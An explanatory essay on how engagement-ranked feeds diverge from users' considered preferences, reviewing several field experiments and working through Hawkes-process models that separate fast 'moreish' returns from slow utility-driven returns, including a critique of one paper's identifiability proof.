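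The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel more of every emotion the survey covered. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.37 for political tweets), while happiness rose by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less anger, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention (whether users come back) and good feelings bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support. If Twitter did tune its ranking for retention, the ranking still made readers angrier.

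The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Users therefore say they want some of the divisive content that an engagement feed shows them.

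*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a wider gap among young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising order less than random orderings did. The self-arranged feeds contained about as much news from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed, so ranking by stated preferences did not narrow people's exposure in that study. The wide gap for news is consistent with the Twitter result, where users rejected the algorithm's choices only on politics.

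The Twitter audit could easily have missed the kind of overuse that affects Ben. It covered only the first ten tweets of each feed, and an earlier study cited by Milli and colleagues found that people view about 30 in a session. In the Kleinberg model, regret comes from the items near the end of a session, so someone can want to see nearly every tweet they rate and still wish they had stopped twenty minutes earlier.

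### Clicks that end in disappointment

Some unwanted use has little to do with self-control. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it "tolerance" when someone opens an item out of curiosity, continues despite doubts and finds that it was not what they wanted. Such a user is more like the person with the confusing tutorial videos than like Ben.

The researchers ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. They found that 94% of respondents had hesitated over a recommended item, and 59% felt frustrated or thought they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then lost interest. This is a judgement after the event, the third reading of utility. The finding that 70% said they would leave a platform where this kept happening deserves less weight, because the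 researchers described an annoying situation and asked for a yes or no, and people who say they would leave often stay.

Zou and colleagues also looked for tolerance in data from Taobao, a shopping platform, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. On Taobao they counted clicks after which the user did not save or buy the product. On Kuaishou they looked at how much of each video people watched. Users with more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. The Taobao result is weak evidence that disappointment drives people away, because the researchers measured both tolerance and activity in clicks. Someone who clicks unusually often one week will tend to have a high tolerance count and will probably click less the next week, whether or not they were disappointed.

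An online test on a Chinese video platform provides better evidence. The platform had trained its ranking model to treat every click as a success. Zou and colleagues changed the label on clicks after which the user watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. They labeled these clicks as failures for two groups of users and as weak successes for two others. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days.

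| Group | Treatment of short views | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Failure | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak success | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak success | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so no single group's result is convincing. But retention rose on 21 of the 28 days, so a small real improvement is likely. Time on the platform fell in three of the four groups, so some of the lost viewing apparently had not been bringing people back. However, nobody asked these users what they thought of the videos, so a higher return rate could reflect either better matches or more tempting videos.

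### Feeds with less divisive content

The largest recent test of replacing engagement ranking found no improvement in people's satisfaction, although we would expect one if engagement ranking shows people much that they do not endorse. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and another added news from credible sources.

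On average across the five alternative rankings, hostility between parties fell slightly, but users reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not change measurably. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The experiment shows that users do not necessarily value a less divisive feed more. It does not show how people would react to a feed based on their own considered preferences, because the researchers chose the new rankings for their expected benefit to society.

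Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave lower ranks to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform, which suggests that the toxic posts had contributed little to that enjoyment.

### How large the gap is, and for whom

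People may exaggerate their regret, because complaining about one's phone is common and socially acceptable. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, more than half said they used their phones too much, 42% said the right amount, and only 0.5% said too little. Exaggeration is a less likely explanation for the limits, since people kept them for weeks and would have given up money for them. But the participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, and its surveys guided them towards limits that matched their stated ideals. Before the study, only 5% had used any app to restrict their phone use. When Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble American adults more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased, but weighting by age or income cannot correct for any special interest participants had in cutting down.

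A reasonable estimate is that adults like these would choose in advance to spend between a sixth and a third less time on social media than they do. The lower figure is the measured effect of the limits, and the upper one includes the modelled effect of habit. Feeds have changed since 2020, and *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, notes that short-form video has grown dramatically. The experiment included nobody under 18.

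The effect of self-control problems varies widely between people. According to the brief, they add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The gap between actual and desired use also depends on the app. On average, participants wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22%, leave email and maps as they were, and listen to slightly more music and podcasts. When the limits reduced use of the six tempting apps, about half of the saved time went to other apps on the phone.

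Much of the remaining use seems worthwhile. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Those who cut down in the experiment reported better concentration, but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The monetary estimates may overstate the platforms' value. The brief cites Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that the apparent benefit to users becomes a loss after counting the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use. A person with perfect self-control may open an app every day because all their friends use it, and still prefer that it didn't exist.

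To correct for differences this large, a platform would need an estimate for each user. Discounting everyone's engagement by a third would be too little for the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day, and it would penalise content that more than a fifth of users watch almost exactly as much as they would choose to. Few users will ever set a limit or answer a survey, but the platform already records when each user comes back.

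## Modelling return visits with a fast and a slow effect

A platform's record of one user's visits is a list of times, such as 8:10 on Monday morning, 10:45 that evening and 9:30 on Wednesday. Agarwal and colleagues treat this list as the outcome of a random process in which every visit makes further visits more likely, briefly through its moreishness and for longer through its utility. If they are right, Ada and Ben could open the app equally often and still leave different records. The mathematics is older than recommender systems, and seismologists, among others, use it to describe how one earthquake sets off the next.

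### From visit times to a rate

A temporal point process is a probability distribution over sequences of event times. Modellers usually specify one through its intensity λ(t), the expected rate of events at time t given everything that happened before then. If a user's intensity is currently 2 visits per day, the chance that they arrive in the next minute is about 2/1,440, or 0.14%.

The simplest case is the Poisson process, in which the intensity is a constant μ. A user with μ = 0.5 visits per day waits two days between visits on average. The chance that they stay away for at least x days is e^(−0.5x), which is 37% for two days and 8% for five. Past visits make no difference, so someone who has already stayed away for five days can still expect to wait two more days, the same as someone who left a minute ago.

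When the intensity varies, the chance of no visit between times s and t is

exp(−∫ λ(τ) dτ), with the integral running from s to t

This holds because the chance of no visit in a very short interval dτ is 1 − λ(τ)dτ, which is almost e^(−λ(τ)dτ), and the chances for successive intervals multiply. The probability density of the next visit falling at t is the chance of no visit before t times λ(t). The intensity therefore determines the distribution of the gaps between visits, and a modeller can also work out the intensity from that distribution. Statisticians who study waiting times call the intensity the hazard.

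A constant intensity is a poor model of users who open an app three times in an hour and then not again for two days. Letting the rate depend on the hour and the weekday would account for busy evenings and weekends, but the rate still wouldn't depend on how good the previous session was.

### Visits that trigger visits

In 1971, according to *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (2025), Alan Hawkes introduced a point process whose intensity depends on its own past. Each event raises the intensity, and the increase then fades. With exponential fading, a Hawkes process has the intensity

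λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − t′))

where the sum runs over all past visit times t′. The baseline rate μ is the rate of visits that would occur without any influence from past visits. The function αβe^(−βx) is the kernel, which says how much a visit still raises the intensity after a delay of x.

The other two parameters, α and β, set the kernel's area and its decay rate. The area, α, is the expected number of later visits that one visit directly triggers, called the visit's infectivity. A higher β makes the effect stronger at first but shorter, without changing the expected number of visits it directly triggers. The average delay before a directly triggered visit is 1/β.

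Suppose μ = 0.3, α = 0.5 and β = 1, and a user visits at times 0 and 1. At time 1.5, the first visit adds 0.5e^(−1.5), or 0.11, and the second adds 0.5e^(−0.5), or 0.30. The intensity is then 0.71, more than twice the baseline. If the user stays away, the intensity falls back towards 0.3.

Many texts, including *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* (2021), write the kernel as αe^(−βx) instead. In that convention, α is the size of the jump at each event, and the expected number of triggered events is α/β. Anyone who copies parameter values from one convention to the other will get the infectivity wrong by a factor of β.

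The infectivity has to stay below 1, and the reason is easiest to see by sorting visits into families. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) attributes this picture to Hawkes and Oakes, who published it in 1974. Some visits occur spontaneously, at the rate μ. Each of them directly triggers α further visits on average, each of those triggers α more, and so on. The expected size of a family, including the visit that started it, is

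1 + α + α² + α³ + … = 1/(1 − α)

and the long-run rate of visits is μ/(1 − α). With μ = 0.3, an infectivity of 0.5 gives families of 2 visits on average and 0.6 visits per unit of time. An infectivity of 0.9 gives families of 10 and a rate of 3, while 0.99 gives families of 100 and a rate of 30. At 1 the sum is infinite. Above 1, each generation is larger on average than the one before, and the number of visits can grow without limit, which no real user's day allows. As *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes, the same number is also the fraction of events that earlier events have triggered. In the first case above, half of the 0.6 visits are spontaneous and half are not.

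Runaway growth is a risk in any model where good sessions lead to more sessions. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a user whose rate of interaction rises whenever the utility of what they consume exceeds a natural decay. If the recommendations are always good enough, the rate rises indefinitely. The paper prevents this by adding a variable for the user's interest, which long consumption depletes. A Hawkes process avoids runaway growth without such a variable as long as its infectivity is below 1.

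In the formula above, every visit has the same effect. A marked point process attaches data, called a mark, to each event, as seismologists attach a magnitude to each earthquake. For a recommender, the mark of a visit is the set of items in the session, and the infectivity can depend on those items. One session might then trigger 0.2 visits on average and another 0.7, depending on what the user watched.

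### Which parameters fit a record best

To fit such a model, a statistician looks for the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. If a user visits at times t₁ to tₖ during a period from 0 to T, the likelihood is

L = λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × … × λ(tₖ) × exp(−∫ λ(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

Each gap contributes the chance that no visit occurred during it, times the intensity at the time of the next visit. The stretch after the last visit contributes only the chance of no visit. Good parameter values therefore give a high intensity when the user visited and a low one otherwise.

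If a user makes k visits in T days, the likelihood under a Poisson process with rate μ is μᵏe^(−μT), which is largest when μ = k/T. Twelve visits in thirty days give an estimate of 0.4 per day. The likelihood doesn't depend on when the visits happened, so it is the same for twelve visits in one weekend as for twelve spread over the month. In a Hawkes process the timing does affect the likelihood, because the intensity at each visit depends on how recent the earlier visits were.

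The complete likelihood of a marked point process would also include the probability of each session's content. Agarwal and colleagues omit this probability because they want to learn how sessions affect return visits rather than how the platform chose the items.

### Earlier models of return

Researchers were predicting return visits well before anyone tried to separate visits driven by impulse from those driven by utility. Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2014) modelled the hazard in *A hazard based approach to user return time prediction*, and Kapoor's doctoral thesis, *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (2014), describes the same approach at greater length. The aim was commercial. A free service has no subscriptions to cancel, so it cannot easily tell when it has lost a user, but with predicted return times it could contact people who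 were unlikely to come back soon.

Kapoor used a Cox model, which starts from a common curve for how the hazard changes with time since the last visit and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the user's history. On data from 73,465 users of a music service, with absences capped at 60 days, the typical prediction error was 16.6 days, compared with 18.1 for the best alternative. On a smaller set of about 1,000 Last.fm users, the curve fell steeply, which means that people were less likely to return soon the longer they had stayed away.

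That decline could occur even if no individual's interest fades. Suppose half of users visit at a constant rate of once a day and the other half at a constant rate of once every ten days. Just after a visit, the average rate is 0.55 per day. Five days later, nearly all the frequent users have returned, and the average rate among those still absent is about 0.11 per day. Kapoor's model partly corrects for this because its features include how often each user had visited before, but the thesis leaves a fuller treatment of differences between users to later work.

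Some of Kapoor's other features were meant to capture satisfaction, including the number of songs a user had played on their last visit. In the Last.fm data, each extra song raised the rate of return by 0.13%, so a hundred extra songs raised it by about 14%. We would expect this if users had enjoyed the music, but also if they had been unable to stop listening.

A year later, Du, Wang and colleagues applied the Hawkes process to the problem in *Time-Sensitive Recommendation From Recurrent User Activities*. They objected that survival analysis, the branch of statistics from which the hazard approach comes, suits a single final event such as a death and often assumes that successive gaps are independent. They gave each user-item pair its own Hawkes process with one exponential kernel. Most users have never tried most items, so the researchers filled in the missing pairs by assuming that users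 and items fall into a limited number of types. They considered the pattern of a user's returns a better measure of satisfaction than ratings or clicks.

Du and colleagues interpret the baseline as a user's long-term preference for an item and the kernel as the influence of recent use, but they treat both as preference. Their system recommends the items with the highest current intensity. An item therefore rises in the ranking just after the user has consumed it, which is also when any impulse to have more of it would be strongest.

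Jing and Smola (2017), in *Neural Survival Recommender*, combined survival analysis with a neural network that processes the sequence of a user's sessions. Their model predicts when the next session will occur and what it will contain. Vassøy, Ruocco and colleagues (2018) report in *Time is of the Essence* that Jing and Smola's model predicted return times with smaller errors than several point-process models, including a Hawkes process. Vassøy and colleagues' own model uses one network for the order of sessions and another for the order of items within a session. Agarwal and colleagues consider Jing and Smola's work the closest to theirs. They say the main difference is that Jing and Smola assume all of a user's choices accord with the user's utility.

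Companies still use returns in this undivided form. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a test at Pinterest in which a model of revisits changed the recommendations on one part of the site. The number of active users rose by 0.1%, sessions longer than five minutes by 0.41% and time in the app by 0.39%. These figures would look much the same whether the extra visits came from people who liked the site better or from people who found it harder to leave alone. Returns are also awkward to train on. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes them as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation, so it looks for behaviour within a session that tends to precede a lasting rise in a user's activity and rewards that instead.

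Two of the older models cannot separate impulse from utility. In Kapoor's Cox model, a feature of the last session multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. In the model of Du and colleagues, items differ in how strongly they affect later use, but the effect of every item fades at the same rate. In both models, content can therefore change how much people return, but it can't make them return sooner without also making them return more. A neural network is flexible enough to learn such a shift in timing, but it would still need a rule for deciding which part of the prediction reflects impulse.

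### Two kernels and two vectors

Agarwal and colleagues supply such a rule by giving each session two kernels. A user's intensity is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where the sum again runs over past visits. The first term in the brackets is the System 1 effect and the second is the System 2 effect. The infectivities α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw in the session at t′. The baseline rate μ and the decay rates β₁ and β₂ belong to the user and stay fixed. The essential assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so that the effect of moreishness fades faster. Agarwal and colleagues justify it by suggesting that people may get bored with visits that offer interaction but no utility.

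The model represents content with item embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe items, with similar lists for similar items. It takes the embeddings as known, because platforms have plenty of data to compute them from, including an item's attributes, its sound and images, and the engagement it receives. Engagement data are used only to compute the embeddings. Everything the system learns about an individual user comes from the times of their visits and the items in each session.

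Each user has two unknown vectors of the same length as the embeddings, u₁ for moreishness and u₂ for utility. An item's moreishness for the user is the dot product of its embedding with u₁, and its utility is the dot product with u₂. For a whole session, the model averages the embeddings of the items into a session vector v and calculates v·u₁ and v·u₂.

These products can be negative, but an infectivity cannot, so a link function must convert each product x into an infectivity. Agarwal and colleagues use (x + 1)/4 in their simulations and as the standard example in their proof. If no vector is longer than 1, x lies between −1 and 1 and each infectivity lies between 0 and 0.5.

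For an illustration with only two numbers per item, suppose u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). A user watches a stunt clip with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) and a prank clip with the embedding (0.4, −0.6). The session vector is (0.6, −0.6), so v·u₁ = 0.6 and v·u₂ = −0.6. The infectivities are

α₁ = (0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.4

α₂ = (−0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.1

On another day, the user watches two language lessons with the embeddings (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.7, 0.7). The session vector is (−0.6, 0.6), and the infectivities are the other way round, 0.1 and 0.4. In this example, the first number in each embedding measures moreishness and the second measures utility. Real embeddings have many more entries, all unlabelled, so the system has to learn from the visits which combinations of them bring the user back, and how soon.

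The link function also keeps the process stable. *Performance of information criteria used for model selection of Hawkes process models* (2017) explains that when a kernel is a sum of exponentials, the infectivities of its terms add up. Stability therefore requires α₁ + α₂ to stay below 1, and the ceiling of 0.5 on each nearly guarantees this. The sum can reach 1 only if the session vector has length 1 and equals both u₁ and u₂, a case Agarwal and colleagues exclude when they prove that their estimates converge to the true values.

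A system can easily update an intensity of this kind by keeping two running totals for each user, one for the fast effect and one for the slow effect. Between visits, each total shrinks at its own decay rate. At each visit, the system adds α₁β₁ to the fast total and α₂β₂ to the slow total. The current intensity is μ plus both totals. Suppose μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and a user has the session of clips at time 0 and the session of lessons at time 0.5. The fast total starts at 1.6, falls to 0.22 just before the second visit, rises to 0.62 with that visit and falls to 0.08 by time 1. Over the same period, the slow total starts at 0.1, falls to 0.06, rises to 0.46 and falls to 0.28. The intensity at time 1 is 0.3 + 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.66.

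*Exponential Kernels with Latency in Hawkes Processes* (2021) gives the same shortcut for calculating the likelihood and traces it to Ogata's 1981 work. Without this shortcut, the calculation needs a term for every pair of visits, or about half a million terms for a thousand visits. The integral in the likelihood also has a simple formula. By time T, the session at t′ has contributed α₁(1 − e^(−β₁(T − t′))) + α₂(1 − e^(−β₂(T − t′))) to the integral.

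### What the model takes for granted

Swapping u₁ with u₂ and β₁ with β₂ leaves the intensity unchanged, a symmetry like the one that hid Ben's moreishness in his session lengths. Here, though, each effect has its own decay rate, so we can tell them apart by assuming that β₁ is larger. The data can show that a user responds to content in two ways, one quick and one slow. The modeller chooses to call the slow one utility, but a habit that lasts for weeks, like the one Allcott and colleagues measured, would also look slow.

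Averaging the items discards a session's length and order. Two comedy clips and sixty similar ones produce the same session vector, and so the same expected number of returns. This is a drawback for people like Ben, whose problem is how long he keeps watching rather than what he watches. If his nine unwanted items resemble the two he wanted, the model cannot detect that the session went on too long. Agarwal and colleagues suggest other summaries, such as weighting items by engagement or condensing the session with a neural network.

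The link function also fixes how many visits a neutral session triggers. When both products are zero, the infectivities are each 0.25, so the session triggers half a visit on average. This is true even for a user whose two vectors are zero, meaning content makes no difference to them. The model therefore cannot describe a person who checks the news every morning regardless of what happened the day before, because it would attribute half of that person's visits to earlier visits. A link with an adjustable scale could fix this. Agarwal and colleagues say they chose their link function to simplify the analysis, and they expect their results to hold for any link that gives different outputs for different inputs.

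Infectivity is never negative, so a session that triggers no returns is the worst the model allows, and no session can push the intensity below the baseline. An upsetting evening on the app may make someone avoid it for a week and visit less often than if they had not opened it that evening, but the model can only represent the evening as triggering no returns.

The baseline is constant in the basic version, so the model ignores sleep, working hours and weekends. Agarwal and colleagues propose a baseline that varies with time to deal with this. A fast effect that lasts a few hours is easy to confuse with daily routine, because people who use an app at nine in the evening are often still awake and free at ten.

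A point process also treats a visit as an instant, and the formula measures delays from the user's arrival. If time is measured in days and β₁ = 4, a ninety-minute session would be long enough for 22% of the fast effect to fade before the user could return. Measuring the delay from the end of the session would avoid this problem. The platform must also decide what counts as a new visit, because someone who closes the app and reopens it two minutes later may have returned on impulse or may be continuing the same visit.

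Users do not influence one another in this model, so the system can fit each user separately. With embeddings of ten numbers, it has to estimate 23 parameters per user: ten for each of the two vectors, two decay rates and the baseline. A person who visits twice a week provides about a hundred visit times a year. For users with so little data, Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling those who behave alike into one "super user" and refining the result for each of them later.

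### Two sessions that bring people back equally often

The sessions of clips and lessons show what the second kernel adds. Call the session of clips A, with infectivities of 0.4 (fast) and 0.1 (slow), and the session of lessons B, with 0.1 and 0.4. The decay rates are 4 and 1, the values that Agarwal and colleagues use in most of their simulations. After a delay of x, the sessions raise the intensity by

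A: 1.6e^(−4x) + 0.1e^(−x)

B: 0.4e^(−4x) + 0.4e^(−x)

Sessions A and B each directly trigger 0.5 visits on average. If one user had only sessions like A, another had only sessions like B, and both had a baseline of 0.3, each user would average 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits per unit of time in the long run. A platform that counted visits would find no difference between the two users.

The visits come at different times, however. Immediately after the session, A raises the intensity by 1.7 and B by only 0.8. The curves cross where 1.2e^(−4x) = 0.3e^(−x), at x = ln(4)/3, or about 0.46. After that, B's effect is larger, and it approaches four times A's as the fast terms decay. The table also gives the chance that the user has come back by each time, assuming a baseline of 0.3 and no earlier visits.

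| Time since session | Effect of A | Effect of B | Returned after A | Returned after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.163 | 0.630 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.46 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 40% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 53% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 66% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 75% | 75% |

The last two columns show a problem with ordinary retention measures, which record whether a user came back within a set period. By time x, session A has directly triggered 0.3(e^(−x) − e^(−4x)) more visits than session B. This difference is positive for every delay, so A looks at least as good as B whatever period the platform chooses. The gap is widest at about 0.46 and then narrows towards zero. A platform that judged sessions by whether users returned within one unit of time would prefer the clips, by 53% to 48%. With a period of three units, the two would look equal, and the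 platform still couldn't tell that the lessons had the more lasting effect.

Session B differs from A in its late visits. After a delay of 1, A has only about 0.04 direct visits still to trigger, while B has about 0.15. To see this, an analyst has to look at the rate at which users return at a given delay, not the total so far, and needs sufficiently precise visit times. Agarwal and colleagues give no unit for their decay rates, but if it is a day, the curves cross after about eleven hours, by which time A has triggered three-quarters of its direct visits. Kapoor's analysis would have missed most of the difference because it recorded only whether a user had visited on a given day, although the Last.fm data gave the time of every song.

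A single return is only weak evidence of which kind of session came before it. With the baseline included, a first return at a delay of 0.1 is about 1.5 times as probable following A as following B, and a first return at a delay of 1 is about 1.4 times as probable following B as following A. Spontaneous visits reduce the contrast. At a delay of 1, the total intensity is 0.37 after A and 0.45 after B, and the baseline accounts for 0.3 of each. The likelihood combines the weak evidence from many returns. If a user tends to return early after sessions with one kind of content and late after sessions with another, the best-fitting u₁ will point towards the first kind and the best-fitting u₂ towards the second.

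### Ranking by the slow vector

Once the system has an estimate of u₂, the basic ranking rule scores each candidate item by v·u₂, where v is the item's embedding, and sorts the items from highest score to lowest. In a typical recommender, this score would replace the weighted sum of predicted likes, shares and viewing time.

In the two-number example, suppose the candidates are a language lesson (−0.3, 0.9), a concert recording (0.5, 0.7) and the stunt clip (0.8, −0.6). Their products with u₂ are 0.9, 0.7 and −0.6, so the lesson comes first and the stunt clip last. Moreishness doesn't affect an item's position, so the concert recording isn't ranked lower for being fairly moreish. This is reasonable, given that people often enjoy content they find hard to put down.

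Agarwal and colleagues also mention a random version, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to e^(v·u₂/c). The constant c, which they call a temperature, controls how much the order varies. With c = 0.5, the lesson would come first 58% of the time, the concert 39% and the stunt clip 3%. Some variety also helps estimation, because a system that offers only lessons collects no data on how this user responds to concerts.

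The rule does not directly use u₁, the decay rates or the baseline, but the system still has to estimate them. If it set the fast effect to zero, the slow term would also have to account for the early returns, and u₂ would absorb some of the moreishness it was supposed to exclude. The stunt clip would then get a high utility score and move up the ranking. The rule therefore depends on separating the two effects accurately. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a long enough record of visits determines both vectors under certain conditions. One is that the platform does not choose a session's content based on the times of the user's earlier visits.

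## When the two effects can be recovered from data

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. The Kleinberg model is not identifiable from session lengths, because swapping moreishness and span leaves their distribution unchanged. In their identifiability theorem, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the kernel of their return-visit model determines both user vectors and both decay rates. They also prove that maximum likelihood estimation is consistent, meaning that the parameter values that make the observed record most probable approach the true values as the record grows.

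The printed proof of identifiability contains an error, but a simpler argument gives the same result for the model itself. The conditions for identifiability are a bigger problem, because most real feeds violate at least one of them.

### What the theorems assume

Each infectivity must be the dot product of a user vector with a known function f of the session vector, plus a known constant. The link (x + 1)/4 meets this condition, with f dividing the session vector by 4 and a constant of 1/4.

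The content of a session must not depend on when the user visited before. In the strict version of this assumption, the time of arrival alone determines what the user sees. Agarwal and colleagues also allow random content if it is independent of past visits. The platform may tailor content to the user's tastes, but not to the times of earlier visits.

Sessions must also vary enough that their vectors span the space of embeddings. With ten numbers per embedding, this requires ten sessions whose vectors are linearly independent. The content must also stay the same during at least one interval, for example because the feed does not refresh between two log-ins a few minutes apart.

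Finally, the decay rates must be positive and different, and both user vectors must have length less than 1. This limit keeps the infectivities above zero. If the fast infectivity were zero in every session, the record would contain no information about the fast decay rate.

### Two borrowed results

A waiting time follows a mixture of exponential distributions if one of several rates is picked at random and the wait is then exponentially distributed with that rate. Agarwal and colleagues rely on Teicher's *Identifiability of Mixtures* (1961) for the result that the distribution of the wait determines the rates and their probabilities. In *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963), Teicher proved this for all finite mixtures of gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential.

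The kernel of a single session is such a mixture multiplied by a constant. Session A in the earlier example had the kernel 1.6e^(−4x) + 0.1e^(−x), with an area of 0.5. Dividing by this area gives the density of a wait whose rate is 4 with probability 80% and 1 with probability 20%. By Teicher's result, no other rates and probabilities give this density. Multiplying the probabilities by the area recovers the infectivities, 0.4 and 0.1.

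The other result is about recovering the kernel from the visits. In *Consistency and Computation of Regularized MLEs for Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2018) studied processes with several types of event that can trigger one another. They proved that different kernels give different intensities, and that maximum likelihood is consistent if the process is stable, the kernels fade fast enough, and the possible parameter values form a closed and bounded set. Requiring β₁ to be larger than β₂ does not give a closed set, so a modeller should also set a minimum gap between them, however small.

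In the theorem of Guo and colleagues, all events of one type have the same kernel, but in the recommender model every session has its own. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability results mainly cover constant infectivities, yet they apply the consistency theorem without adapting it. The literature only partly covers kernels that vary between events. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (Bonnet, Dion-Blanc and Sadeler Perrin, 2024) shows that some marked Hawkes processes are identifiable if the marks differ enough, but it states its convergence theorem only for unmarked processes.

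The theorem does apply directly when a platform has a fixed number of session types and picks one at random for each visit, choosing type k with probability pₖ. If we treat each type as a separate kind of event, a session of type j raises the rate of type-k visits by pₖ times the kernel of type j. This increase depends only on the delay, as Guo and colleagues require. The consistency theorem is therefore well supported for a randomised experiment, but less so for an ordinary feed.

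### The error in the printed proof

A session's effect depends on its calendar time, which determines what the user saw, and on the delay since then, which determines how far the effect has faded. The proof uses t for both. Its formula for the kernel multiplies the exponentials at delay t by the content offered at calendar time t. Taken literally, the effect of any session after five days would depend on what the platform showed on day five of the record.

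This causes trouble in the last step. Suppose two users have the same decay rates and the same kernel. Let a be the difference between their fast vectors and b the difference between their slow vectors. The proof arrives at

(aβ₁e^(−β₁t) + bβ₂e^(−β₂t)) · f(t) = 0 for every t

where f(t) comes from the session at time t. It concludes that the vector in brackets must be zero, because the session vectors span the space. But this vector changes with t, and the equation compares it with only one session vector at each moment. A vector that turns can stay at right angles to another one that turns with it.

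A three-dimensional example shows that the identifiability theorem is false for the kernel as printed. Let the decay rates be 4 and 1, a = (0.5, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0.5, 0), so that the vector in brackets is (2e^(−4t), 0.5e^(−t), 0). Suppose the session vector is (0, 0, 1) for a while and then points in the direction (e^(−t), −4e^(−4t), 0). The dot product is always zero, so a user with these two vectors has the same printed kernel as a user whose vectors are both zero. All the theorem's assumptions hold, including that the session vectors span the space and that the content stays fixed for an interval.

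The example does not apply to the model itself, in which a session's content stays the same while its effect fades, so each session vector is compared with the whole curve instead of a single point on it.

### A simpler argument

Suppose the record starts when the user joins. Until the first visit, the intensity is the baseline μ, so the distribution of the first wait determines μ. *Bayesian estimation of nonlinear Hawkes process* (2021) uses a similar idea in its identifiability proofs, which are based on the wait for the next event once the influence of earlier ones has ended. After the first session, the intensity is μ plus that session's kernel until the user returns. The user may return after any length of time, so the distribution of the second wait determines the kernel at every delay. Each user has only one first session, but identifiability is about what could be learned from an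 unlimited number of such records.

Suppose two settings of the parameters give this session the same kernel. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves a sum of at most four exponentials that is zero at every delay. If we divide this sum by its slowest-decaying exponential, all the other terms vanish as the delay grows, so the coefficient of the slowest must be zero. Repeating this shows that every coefficient is zero. A decay rate that appeared in only one setting would have a positive coefficient with nothing to cancel it. The two settings must therefore have the same pair of decay rates and the same infectivity for each.

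This property of exponentials is called linear independence, and it also explains Teicher's result. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Tallis and Chesson, 1982) states the general rule that a finite mixture is identifiable if and only if its components are linearly independent.

The user vectors can then be found by solving linear equations. Each session's fast infectivity gives one equation for u₁, and its slow infectivity gives one for u₂. If each vector has ten numbers, ten sufficiently different sessions determine both. The content does not have to stay the same over any interval.

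The sessions of clips and lessons from the earlier example are not different enough to determine u₂ = (a, b). Their vectors, (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), are negatives of each other, so both sessions give the same equation, a − b = −1. The vectors (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0) all satisfy it, but they result in different utility scores for the concert recording, whose embedding is (0.5, 0.7). The scores are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5 respectively. A session with only that recording has a slow infectivity of 0.425, which adds the equation 0.5a + 0.7b = 0.7 and leaves (0, 1) as the only solution.

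### Which effect is utility

The identifiability theorem requires only that the decay rates differ. This is not quite enough, because the labels of the kernel's two components can still be swapped. Only the model's assumption that moreishness fades faster determines which component is which.

If this assumption is wrong for some user, the method will still recover both components but will mislabel them. Suppose someone returns for weeks to a game they wish they had never started, and uses a helpful tax guide for one afternoon. The slow vector will point towards the game, and a platform that ranks by it will promote similar games. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

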